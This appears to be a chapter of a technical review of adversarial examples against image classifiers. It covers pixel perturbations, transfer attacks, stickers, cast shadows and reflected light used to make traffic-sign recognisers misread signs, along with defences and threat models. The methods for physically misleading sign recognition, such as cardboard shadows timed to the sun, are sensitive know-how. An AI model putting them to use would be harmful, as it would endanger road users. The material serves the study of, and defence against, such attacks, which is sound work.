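They find the errors worrying because nobody has to add anything artificial to an image to cause one. For a camera that nobody is trying to fool, though, the error rate under random lighting matters more than how often a search finds an error. One could measure that rate with the same renderer by drawing a few hundred random lightings for each scene, with the object and viewpoint fixed.

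## Altered pixels and stickers on a stop sign

The lighting search in the previous section could adjust a few dozen numbers at most. A search that changes each pixel separately can adjust thousands, and people find the changes much harder to notice. The term "adversarial example" comes from this kind of work.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r that label. All pixel values had to stay between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). Finding the exact answer is too hard in general, so the researchers used a standard optimisation method to make this sum as small as possible:

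c × (size of r) + loss(x + r, l)

The first term keeps the change small, and the second moves the network's answer towards the wrong label. The number c sets the balance between them.

The researchers report finding such a change for every image they tried, in every network they studied. They got AlexNet to label photographs of quite different things "ostrich" by changing the pixel values by about 0.0065 on average, less than two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

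Random changes did less harm than changes found by searching for errors, even when the random ones were much larger. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. Changes found by search reduced its accuracy to zero, though they were about one sixteenth as large. The researchers suggested that the errors might lie in tiny pockets scattered among the correctly classified images, so that every image has one nearby but random noise almost never hits it.

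### Adding up 150,528 small changes

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation that doesn't need pockets. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If a search may change each value by at most ε, it does best to raise the values with positive weights and lower those with negative ones. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total is

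change in score = ε × average size of the weights × number of inputs

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and the search changes each value by 0.01, or about 2.5 steps out of 255. Each change moves the score by only 0.0001, but together they move it by about 15.

If we instead choose at random whether to raise or lower each value, about half of the changes push the score up and half push it down. They nearly cancel, so the score typically changes by only about 0.04 (0.0001 × √150,528). Both patterns change every value by 0.01, but the deliberately chosen one has almost 400 times the effect.

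Suppose the label changes when the score moves by 5. The chosen pattern is then three times as strong as necessary. With random signs, we would typically have to change each value by about 1.3 to move the score by 5, which is more than the whole range from black to white. The gap grows with the number of values. With only 100 values, the chosen pattern would be just 10 times as effective as a random one.

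Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, though nonlinear, behave in nearly linear ways because designers build them to be easy to train. If so, a simple attack should work on them. The fast gradient sign method calculates, once per image, whether raising each input value would raise the loss, then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, it made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the mistakes. A change of 0.25 would be obvious in a photograph, but the digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them.

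Training with random noise therefore also protects poorly against chosen patterns. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with each pixel randomly raised or lowered by ε, and it still misclassified 86.2% of the images from the fast method. With adversarial training, the error rate fell to 17.9%. Zhang and colleagues report a similar result for small photographs from the Tiny-ImageNet collection, where networks trained with random noise had about 0% accuracy under a search, the same as networks with ordinary training.

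The linear account doesn't describe real networks exactly. Many networks are made of many linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial example usually lie on different pieces. The route between them also crossed more pieces than a route in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the account's basic assumption. The finding does rule out a single straight slope from one image to the other, but small effects can still add up across several pieces if the slopes are broadly similar. The arithmetic above therefore remains a good explanation of why a chosen pattern affects the output so much more than noise does.

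### Patterns that work on other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether networks also misclassify adversarial examples made for a different network. They divided the 60,000 training digits into two halves, then trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half and a third network on the second half. They made adversarial examples for one of the first two networks and tested all three networks on them. The table shows the percentage of these images that each network misclassified.

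| Change to the digits | Network under attack | Different layers, same half | Same layers, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched, average size 0.06 | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Searched, enlarged to 0.1 | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

At their original size, the changes had little effect on the third network, which had trained on none of the same digit images as the first. The search stops at the smallest change that makes the first network misclassify an image, and a slightly different network may need a slightly larger one. When the researchers made the changes larger but kept their pattern, the third network misclassified 43% of the images.

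The linear account also offers a reason for this. Networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a pattern that agrees with one network's weights partly agrees with another's. In the example above, a pattern that agrees with two thirds of a second network's weights and disagrees with the rest would still move that network's score by 5. Averaging several networks should then be a weak defence, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that a group of twelve still misclassified 87.9% of the digits altered to fool just one member.

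Transfer matters for security because an attacker can build an adversarial example with their own model and use it on a system whose inner workings they don't know. But not all adversarial examples transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that exploit patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which come from weaknesses in one set of weights. An attacker without access to the target would have less use for the second kind.

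### Stickers on a real sign

An attacker at the roadside can change the sign but can't edit the camera's pixels. A camera may not pick up very faint changes to the sign, a printer can't reproduce every colour, and the sign looks different from each distance and angle. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues designed stickers to account for these limits in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017).

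They worked in four steps:

1. Photograph signs from different distances and angles and in different light. Make further versions by cropping the pictures, changing their brightness and distorting their shape.
2. Search for a change anywhere on the sign, using a penalty that favours altering few pixels. The altered pixels show where the classifier is most easily misled.
3. Restrict the change to a few patches in those areas, shaped like graffiti or abstract art, and search again.
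4. Print the result, cut it out and stick it on the sign.

The second search makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ × (size of the change) + (penalty for unprintable colours) + (average loss for the wrong label over the sampled pictures)

The stickers work on the road because of the average in the last term. A pattern that worked from only one position would score badly.

The researchers attacked two classifiers they had built. LISA-CNN, a small network for 17 kinds of American sign, was 91% accurate on its test set. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs with American stop signs added, was 95.7% accurate. For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away. For the moving tests, they filmed it with a smartphone on the car while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The table shows the percentage of images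 in which the classifier labeled the stop sign as the speed limit sign the researchers had chosen.

| Classifier | Change to the stop sign | Stationary pictures | Frames from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Printed poster covering the sign | 100 | 100 |
| LISA-CNN | Stickers like graffiti lettering | 66.7 | – |
| LISA-CNN | Black and white abstract stickers | 100 | 84.8 |
| GTSRB-CNN | Black and white abstract stickers | 80 | 87.5 |

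Both classifiers identified the unaltered sign correctly in the comparison pictures, so the posters and stickers caused the errors. A car that took a majority vote over the frames would also have misclassified the sign. But some of the errors were by small margins. From 5 feet away at a 45° angle, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "Stop" 31%.

The test conditions favoured the attack, because the researchers had full access to both classifiers and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With less exact cropping, LISA-CNN gave the label the researchers had chosen about 70% of the time, and a wrong label of any kind 90% of the time. GTSRB-CNN gave the chosen label about 60% of the time, and was wrong every time. They did not control the light during the tests, so the results don't show how well the stickers work in shade or bright sun.

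### The same kind of attack on commercial cars

A car on sale today has to find the sign in the whole camera picture, and an attacker usually can't inspect its software. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four commercial cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The attacks were meant to hide a sign from the car. One was adapted from the method Eykholt and colleagues had used to try to make a classifier misread a sign.

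The researchers had to rebuild all three attacks because none of the original teams had released their code. They designed stickers to fool two publicly available detection models, put the stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs, and drove towards the signs. Not every car could recognise both kinds of sign, so they tested 30 combinations of attack, model, sign and car, three times each.

The stickers worked every time in two of the 30 combinations, both with a stop sign and the same car, and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was therefore only 6.67%, even though one car had a serious weakness. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when transferring the attacks to other models. One of the two successful combinations used the adapted version of Eykholt and colleagues' method, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original tests.

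Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the failures. Three of the four cars stored a sign once they had detected it. After the researchers showed a sign for one second and removed it for a minute, these cars still displayed it at the right place. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car could detect it. To make the car display a sign that isn't there, a fake needs to work only once. If an attack has a chance x of working at each of m separate moments, then

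chance of hiding a sign = xᵐ
chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five independent moments, it has about a 3% chance of hiding a sign at all five and about a 97% chance of faking one at least once. When Wang and colleagues applied a similar calculation to the adapted version of Eykholt and colleagues' method, its success rate against a known model fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. The stickers hid the sign in every frame at 25–30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5–10 metres.

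The calculation assumes that success at one moment doesn't affect success at the next. But a car that misses a sign in one frame is probably more likely to miss it in the next, so the true chance of hiding the sign may be higher. Storing signs also can't be the whole explanation, because the stickers never worked on the one car that didn't store signs. The speed of the tests may have mattered too. The researchers drove at 5 mph on a rooftop car park, so the car had about 22 seconds to detect the sign over the last 50 metres. At 30 mph it would have had less than 4 seconds.

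The tests were run on sunny afternoons in nearly constant light, so they didn't measure error rates in difficult lighting. But storing detected signs should also help with brief natural errors. If a branch shades a sign when the car is close, the car may already have detected the sign from farther away.

### Predictive patterns that people don't see

The cases so far suggest that lighting may confuse a classifier because its training pictures contained too little of that lighting, while a chosen pattern works because thousands of small effects add up. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that images contain patterns that predict the label well but that people don't recognise and a small change can destroy. These patterns, which they call non-robust features, could connect the two explanations. Using them helps a classifier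 minimise its average loss.

To test this, they altered images slightly so that a classifier gave them a different label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those labels. For example, they might slightly alter a picture of a dog and label it "cat". To a person, the training set is full of wrong labels, but the new network could classify ordinary, unaltered images. The small changes must therefore have contained information about real cats.

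Experiments with filtered photographs also show that networks can use patterns people barely see. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) removed everything but very fine detail from ImageNet pictures. The results looked almost blank to people, but a network trained on such pictures classified more than half of them correctly.

On this view, a non-robust feature is a shortcut like the weather in the tank story, except that an attacker deliberately uses a search to break its link to the label. But this resemblance doesn't show that the same patterns are involved in both kinds of error. People can easily see a shadow, and it changes pixels by much more than the attacks in the digit and ostrich examples do.

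Later work disputes how separate these features are from the ones people use, and how useful they are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in general, arguing that if they were, networks should be able to learn good descriptions of images from them alone. The bugs described earlier are also an exception, since they don't use such features at all.

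### From errors in noise to nearby errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that if a classifier misclassifies even a few copies of an image with random noise added, we should expect to find a misclassified image very close to the original.

Their example uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. Suppose we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value, and a linear classifier then gets 1% of the noisy pictures wrong. The boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, so only the part of the noise perpendicular to it affects the answer. That part is a single random number, also with a standard deviation of 0.1. Such a number exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the boundary must be 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23 away.

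A typical noisy picture is about 5.54 (0.1 × √3,072) away from the original, because the noise in all 3,072 directions counts towards the distance. The nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the original, although noise causes an error only once in 100 tries.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the distances to the nearest errors were roughly what the linear calculation predicts. They also use a theorem that holds for any classifier. If a classifier gets 1% of such noisy pictures wrong, at least half of the noisy pictures must lie within 0.23 of an error. The theorem doesn't guarantee an error near the original, noise-free picture. The evidence for those errors comes from the experiments.

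The same calculation shows how hard it is to remove nearby errors. Moving the boundary from 0.23 to 0.5 would require reducing the error rate in noise from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10 million. An average-case test with 10,000 noisy pictures could not distinguish a classifier with that lower rate from one that never makes an error.

It is less clear how much of this applies to lighting, because noise can change every pixel independently, while a single lamp changes all of them together. Using a tennis ball and a cardboard box, Belhumeur and Kriegman showed that most lighting changes to an object lie in only a few dimensions. If Ford and colleagues' calculation used three dimensions instead of 3,072, a typical noisy example would be only 0.17 from the original image, closer than the nearest error at 0.23. We should therefore expect a smaller gap between errors found by chance and errors found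 by search when the search is limited to moving a lamp than when it can vary the light at many points separately.

Small changes can also cause errors when nobody chose them to fool the network. Ford and colleagues tested a network on noisy ImageNet pictures and got 57% accuracy. Its accuracy was 10% on the versions published with ImageNet-C, which differ only by JPEG compression, a difference people can hardly see.

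### Training for the worst case, and fog

Adversarial training reduces designed errors but not all natural ones, which suggests that the two don't have exactly the same cause. Ford and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on images with noise or blur but lowered it on images with fog or low contrast. On the strongest contrast corruption, accuracy was 85.7% with ordinary training and 55.3% with adversarial training.

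Yin and colleagues investigated why, using CIFAR-10 pictures with the kinds of corruption used in ImageNet-C. They compared ordinary training with three alternatives: adding random noise, adversarial training, and AutoAugment, which applies a mix of changes to the training pictures. They removed brightness and contrast changes from AutoAugment because the test also included them. The table shows part of the results, as percentage accuracies averaged over five strengths of corruption.

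| Pictures | Ordinary | Random noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 96.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |

Some of the accuracy lost through adversarial training has nothing to do with light. The adversarially trained network was already 9 points less accurate than the ordinary network on unaltered pictures, and changing the brightness lowered its accuracy almost no further. Changing the contrast lowered its accuracy by about 10 points from its own score on unaltered pictures, compared with 14 for the ordinary network. Fog shows the harm from adversarial training more clearly, with a loss of about 15 points compared with 6 for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues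 report a much larger drop for contrast, but that figure is for the strongest setting.

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by the frequency of the changes. High-frequency changes, such as noise, vary from one pixel to the next, while low-frequency changes, such as fog, vary slowly across the picture. Training on noise or adversarial examples teaches the network to ignore fine detail and rely more on the broad pattern of light and dark, so it handles high-frequency changes better but low-frequency ones worse. Gradual shading across a surface is also a low-frequency change, so adversarial training on pixels might make a network more sensitive to it, though Yin and colleagues didn't test this.

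Frequency doesn't explain everything. The researchers also trained a network on random patterns with the same mix of frequencies as fog, and its accuracy at the second-strongest fog setting fell from 90.7% to 71.8%. Training on patterns that are statistically similar to a natural change can therefore make a network worse at handling the real change.

AutoAugment did better than ordinary training on 14 of the 15 corruptions, including contrast and fog. This supports training on images altered in many different ways when nobody is trying to fool the system, but it doesn't show that such training protects against an attacker searching for changes that cause errors.

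### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench is the best-known leaderboard for robustness to pixel changes found by search. It scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, and counts a picture as correct only if none of them changes the model's answer. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered pictures, took 98 CIFAR-10 models and 30 ImageNet models from RobustBench.

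ImageNet models have become more robust, but attacks still make them much less accurate. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested a selection of RobustBench models on 1,000 pictures, changing each pixel value by up to 4/255 (about 0.016). A model from 2020 was 70.5% accurate on unaltered pictures and 40.0% accurate under AutoAttack. A transformer-based model from 2024 was 79.1% accurate on unaltered pictures and 53.1% under attack. The selection left out several strong models, so these are not the best results on the RobustBench leaderboard.

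New defences still appear regularly. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a mid-sized network using a defence published in 2025 correctly classified 86.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 49.1% under AutoAttack. The paper proposes its own defence and describes some loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures as a common effect of adversarial training.

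These scores apply only to changes within the allowed size. In the example from the first section, a cast shadow lowers a white patch from 0.85 to 0.17. That change of 0.68 is more than 40 times the ImageNet limit, so a model could have the highest score and still misread a half-shaded sign.

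## A shadow placed on a traffic sign

The stickers in the previous section had to be attached to the sign and looked like vandalism, whereas a shadow requires no contact and drivers see shaded signs every day. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) made networks misread traffic signs by casting an ordinary shadow on them, using a search to choose where it fell.

### A triangle and a lightness factor

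To draw a shadow on a photograph, the researchers first converted the image to LAB, a colour system that stores lightness in one number (L) and colour in two others (A and B). They then multiplied L by a factor k inside a triangle, left A and B unchanged, and converted the image back. Any part of the triangle outside the sign had no effect.

Zhong and colleagues measured 400 photographs from a collection of shadow pictures to find a realistic value for k. On average, L in the shaded areas was 0.43 times its value in the lit areas, while A and B were 0.99 and 0.90 times theirs. Real shadows therefore changed mainly the lightness, which is consistent with the model. The value of k varied widely between pictures, so they tested values from 0.20, a very dark shadow, to 0.70, a faint one.

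The model is only approximate, because L is not proportional to the amount of light. By the standard formula for lightness, multiplying L by 0.43 lowers the first section's white paint from 0.85 to about 0.115 and its black paint from 0.05 to about 0.013. The white is then about 9 times as bright as the black, while an ideal shadow on matte paint would keep the original ratio of 17. The computed shadow may therefore make lettering harder to read than a real one does.

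### Searching with a swarm

Six numbers describe the triangle, two for each corner. Zhong and colleagues looked for triangles that would cause a misclassification using particle swarm optimisation, a black-box search method. It tests a group of triangles at once and measures the network's confidence in the correct label for each. Every triangle then moves towards its own best position so far and the best position found by the group. The search stops when the network's predicted label changes. If it runs out of rounds first, it starts again from new positions, up to four times.

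The researchers used the same two datasets and network designs as Eykholt and colleagues, with LISA-CNN for American signs and GTSRB-CNN for German ones. Both networks misclassified at most 1% of the unaltered signs. The table shows the attack success rates, in percent, and the average number of queries (pictures submitted to the network) per successful search.

| Shadow factor k | LISA: success | LISA: queries | GTSRB: success | GTSRB: queries |
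|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (dark) | 100.00 | 26.6 | 97.37 | 98.3 |
| 0.43 (average) | 98.23 | 91.2 | 90.47 | 126.8 |
| 0.55 | 93.18 | 169.2 | 84.25 | 188.3 |
| 0.70 (faint) | 72.71 | 293.4 | 66.73 | 343.4 |

Even with faint shadows, the search succeeded on about two thirds of the German signs. Shapes with more corners worked better. With nine corners, the search succeeded on 97.59% of the German signs, but such shadows look less natural and are harder to cast.

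These are worst-case results for well-lit signs. Zhong and colleagues removed every picture where the sign was already dark, including some where it was in shadow. That makes sense for testing added shadows, but the removed pictures could have shown how well the networks classified naturally shaded signs.

### Cardboard outdoors and a torch indoors

For the physical trials, the search averaged over varied pictures, as the sticker search had. It scored each triangle on the original and ten copies with random changes in perspective, brightness, blur, resolution and shadow strength. Once a triangle caused a misclassification, a second search moved it to produce the same misclassification more reliably.

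The researchers shaded an American 25 mph sign outdoors with a piece of cardboard and filmed it while moving the camera closer. The network misclassified all 220 frames, 95.91% of them as "speed limit 35", so a majority vote over the frames would not have corrected the error.

The indoor trial used a torch as the light source in a dark stairwell. The researchers filmed 100 frames of each of four speed limit signs. The network misclassified every frame of three signs and 95% of the frames of the fourth. It usually classified the 45 mph sign as "signal ahead", so its errors were not always confusions with a similar speed.

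In the outdoor trial, Zhong and colleagues cropped the sign out of each frame by hand, as Eykholt and colleagues had done. They report no comparison video of the outdoor sign with the shadow placed at random. The trial shows that cardboard can reproduce a computed shadow, but not how much the shadow's exact position mattered.

### A shadow that moves with the sun

Cardboard fixed in front of a sign casts a shadow that moves during the day. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use this to make the sign misleading only at a chosen time, such as the morning rush hour. They simulated this with eight German speed limit signs facing south at a latitude of 45°, each with a card one metre in front of it. They chose 8:30 a.m. and calculated the shadow for every second from 8:25 to 8:35.

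All eight signs became misleading around the chosen time, for periods of dozens of seconds to several minutes. In the example the researchers describe in detail, the network classified a 30 km/h sign correctly until 8:28:07. It then classified the sign as 80 km/h for two minutes and as 20 km/h for most of the next minute, and was correct again after 8:30:52.

The error lasted 165 seconds, or about 0.4% of a twelve-hour day:

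165 ÷ (12 × 60 × 60) = 0.0038

This assumes the network reads the sign correctly for the rest of the day, which the ten-minute simulation can't confirm. If that assumption holds, someone who photographs the sign at 100 random times during the day has about a one-in-three chance of catching the error, whereas the attacker knows when it occurs.

A branch or another sign could cast the same shadow by accident, but a random test would rarely include this because the object must have an edge in the right place and the photograph must be taken at the right time. If one sign in 500 had an object nearby whose shadow could cause such an error, only about 8 in a million random photographs of signs would show that shadow, and a test with 10,000 photographs would probably contain none.

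The error can still recur for people who pass at the same time each day. Near an equinox, the shadow in this simulation slides 4 to 5 cm across the sign during the 165 seconds, and the seasonal change in the sun's path moves the 8:30 shadow by about 3 cm from one day to the next. The shadow could therefore leave the harmful spot within a few days. Near a solstice, the sun's path hardly changes from day to day, so the error could return every clear morning for a week or more.

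### Shadows that nobody searched for

Zhong and colleagues' main results have no control group of signs with randomly placed shadows, so we can't tell how much of the 98% and 90% is due to the search. But with dark shadows (k = 0.20), the search needed only about 27 queries on average to fool LISA-CNN. Each search begins with arbitrary triangles, so for many of these signs, a dark shadow that causes an error is probably easy to find by chance. Fainter shadows took more queries, which suggests that harmful positions are rarer for them.

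In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) tested shadows that were not chosen to fool a classifier. They used video-editing software to add vertical bands of shadow, at five strengths, to video of Belgian streets. They then tested simple classifiers and a small neural network on 3,334 signs at each strength. Accuracy fell only slightly as the shadows got darker, but severe overexposure lowered the accuracy of every method by at least 27%. The comparison with Zhong and colleagues' study is loose because the networks and signs differ, but it suggests that a shadow's position matters a great deal.

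### Training with random shadows

Zhong and colleagues considered adversarial training too slow because it would require a new search for every training picture in every round. Instead, they added a shadow with a random position and strength to each picture. They call this a modified form of adversarial training, but it is closer to ordinary data augmentation because they did not use a search to choose the shadows. The table shows accuracy and robustness, in percent, at k = 0.43. Robustness here means the share of signs for which the search failed.

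| Network | Accuracy on unaltered signs | Robustness | Queries when the search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 99.63 | 1.73 | 91 |
| LISA-CNN, random shadows | 99.56 | 40.93 | 850 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 99.00 | 9.53 | 127 |
| GTSRB-CNN, random shadows | 98.91 | 25.57 | 465 |

The training barely reduced accuracy on unaltered signs and made the search much harder, but the search still succeeded on 59% of the American signs and 74% of the German ones. Random shadows helped more than random noise had in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment with digits. One likely reason is that seven numbers describe a shadow, so random examples cover the possibilities better than random noise over hundreds of pixels.

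Mazhar and Kober (2021) had already proposed adding random shadows and highlights to training images to handle ordinary changes in lighting. In *Random Shadows and Highlights*, they reported that this made networks more robust to such changes and reduced overfitting.

Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, combined random shadows with an extra input that depends less on the light. This input was either an edge map or a black-and-white map that records whether each pixel is brighter than a weighted average of the 3 × 3 pixels around it. If a shadow dims all nine pixels by the same factor, the comparison gives the same result, so the black-and-white map changes mainly along the shadow's border.

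When Wang, Mayor and colleagues ran Zhong and colleagues' attack code, 78.0% of the German signs withstood it with edge maps and 76.6% with brightness maps. With random shadows alone, 28.4% did, slightly more than in the original study. The maps may not account for all of the improvement, because Wang, Mayor and colleagues also rotated, shifted and slanted the training pictures. The attack still succeeded on more than one sign in five, and despite their paper's title, they consider the result insufficient for a task as critical as reading road signs.

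### A spot of reflected sunlight

Adding light to a sign can also cause errors. In *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto signs by day and a torch to light them at night. Extra light makes red paint look paler and produces reflections on black paint. Multiplying L, as Zhong and colleagues did, does not reproduce these effects, so Hsiao, Huang and colleagues trained a neural network on pairs of pictures, with and without a spot of light, to predict what a spot would look like on a given sign.

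Their search adjusts only three numbers, two for the spot's position and one for its size. It shifts the spot slightly in each direction, measures how the loss changes, and moves the spot in the direction that raises the loss fastest. With 120 queries per sign, it succeeded on 61–82% of daytime pictures and 87–99% of night-time ones, depending on the classifier and dataset. The researchers had excluded pictures that were very dark or of medium brightness.

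Hsiao and colleagues suggest that the classifiers trained on the German dataset did worse at night because it has few night pictures. They say the American dataset, which has many, shows no such trend. But the attack's success rate against one of the two classifiers trained on the American dataset also rose at night, from 73% to 99%, so a lack of night pictures can't be the full explanation. A spot of light also stands out more on a dark sign, as their photographs show.

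They then tested four road signs on their campus. For each one, they filmed 20 seconds of light moving over the sign, adjusted the light-predicting network to match the footage, and ran the search. The classifier misread all four signs, both with the mirror by day and with the torch at night. These were real signs in their usual places, but four are too few to give a reliable success rate.

Adversarial training on pictures produced by the search cut the attack's daytime success rate from 61–82% to 12–21%. JPEG compression and two other ways of cleaning up the input changed the rate by only a few points. The rate after adversarial training is much lower than the rate for shadows after training on random shadows. But a round spot gives the attacker fewer options than a triangle, so this doesn't prove that examples found by search are better for training than random ones.

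The researchers note that such errors "may happen even without any attackers", since windows reflect sunlight and a car's own headlights can light a sign unevenly. They did not measure how often this happens. Another reflected-light attack, *RFLA* (2023), succeeded in 81.25% of physical tests with sunlight and 87.5% with a torch. Both rates were the same for all three classifiers, which suggests there were few test pictures.

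### Later tests on other signs and larger networks

Etim and Szefer (2024), in *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*, repeated the shadow attack on five American signs from Google Street View. The original method needs an outline of the sign in every picture, which they generated automatically by detecting edges and keeping the largest closed shape. LISA-CNN misread all five signs, with 78–94% confidence. The shadows were digital, and five signs are again too few to estimate the success rate reliably.

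Their defence compares the current picture with three older Street View pictures of the same sign and takes a majority vote. It corrected all the errors in their test. It should also help with accidental shadows, since older pictures rarely have the same shadow in the same place. But it would give the wrong answer if the road authority had recently replaced the sign with a different one.

LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN are small networks, and a larger one might make fewer errors. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) ran both kinds of search against GTSRB-CNN, then tested four larger networks on the resulting images. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

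| Network | Unaltered signs | Searched shadows | Searched spots of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.0 | 61.4 | 75.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 96.1 | 56.7 | 73.8 |
| Swin-T | 99.5 | 71.1 | 75.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.0 | 68.1 | 71.1 |

The larger networks misread 29–43% of the shaded signs, even though the search was never run against those networks. The errors are therefore not limited to one small network, though many of them depend on which network the search targeted. A search run directly against one of the larger networks would probably cause more errors.

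Training with random blur and noise, a common defence, lowered accuracy on the shaded signs by about 13 points for three of the networks and 23 for the fourth. This fits Yin and colleagues' results for fog and contrast, since a shadow, like them, changes the broad pattern of light and dark. MohajerAnsari and colleagues' own method trains the network to match each sign with a written description of it. It raised accuracy on shaded signs by 3 to 12.5 points without using shadows in training.

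None of these studies tested a complete car. Wang and colleagues tested stickers, which mostly failed on commercial cars, but did not test shadows. *Trapped by Their Own Light* (2025) reports success rates of at least 60% on two 2024 car models with another light-based method, patches that reflect light back towards its source. But the patches have to be attached to the sign, so the result is only weak evidence about shadows.

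### What a real attacker would do

Much research on adversarial examples limits the attacker to changes that people can hardly see. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system where an attacker would need to keep a change undetectable, and found no compelling case. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to evade detection, because the viewers don't mind. Being less noticeable may help an attacker avoid blame or continue for longer, but it is seldom essential.

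They apply the same reasoning to stop signs. An attacker who wants cars to miss one can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to handle a missing stop sign safely.

The shadow attack supports the first part of this argument. Anyone can see the shadow, but it escapes attention because it looks normal, which makes it what Gilmer and colleagues call a "non-suspicious" input.

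Their second point weakens the case for the shadow as a practical threat. The shadow may look innocent, but a piece of cardboard fixed a metre in front of a road sign looks suspicious, and so does a person aiming a mirror at one. Knocking the sign over is easier, but the shadow's main advantage is that it can make a car read a different speed limit for a few minutes and leave the sign looking untouched once someone removes the card.

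An attacker may not need a card. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the system will get an ordinary input wrong. Any classifier that makes errors is vulnerable to this. They conclude that a defence which lowers ordinary accuracy should be presumed to make a system less secure. An attacker could look for a traffic sign that cars misclassify when a tree shades it, and note the time of day when this happens.

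Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with his colleagues about how much we can learn about security from the ordinary error rate. He argues that it also matters whether an error is easy to find, whether other models share it and whether an attacker can repeat it. The error on the simulated 30 km/h sign lasts only 165 seconds, so it barely affects average accuracy, but anyone who knows when it occurs can find it again on the next clear morning.

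## Relit photographs and spotlights: vision-language models and robots

The classifiers in the shadow experiments learnt from small collections of road-sign pictures. Vision-language models train on far larger collections of captioned pictures, which include many more kinds of lighting. If unusual light causes errors mainly because training pictures lack variety, these models should make fewer such errors.

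CLIP-type models can classify a picture without training on the task. One network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each candidate label, such as "dog" or "stop sign". The model picks the label whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. In *When Lighting Deceives* (ICCV computer vision conference, 2025), Liu and colleagues tested four such models on photographs with altered lighting.

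### Three simulated lamps

The researchers took 300 clear photographs in 30 categories from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The models had to choose between COCO's 80 labels. Nobody can go back and move the lamps in an old photograph, so the researchers used IC-Light, a generative model that redraws a picture under new lighting. It receives the photograph and a map of where the light should fall. Each of three simulated lamps adds a soft spot to the map:

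brightness at a point = I × exp(−d² ÷ 2r²)

I is the lamp's strength, d is the distance from the centre of the spot, and r is the spot's radius. The light falls to 61% of its peak at distance r and 14% at 2r. Each lamp has a strength, a radius and two position coordinates, so 12 numbers describe all three lamps. These numbers don't include colour or depth, so IC-Light has to infer how the light would fall on the object's shape.

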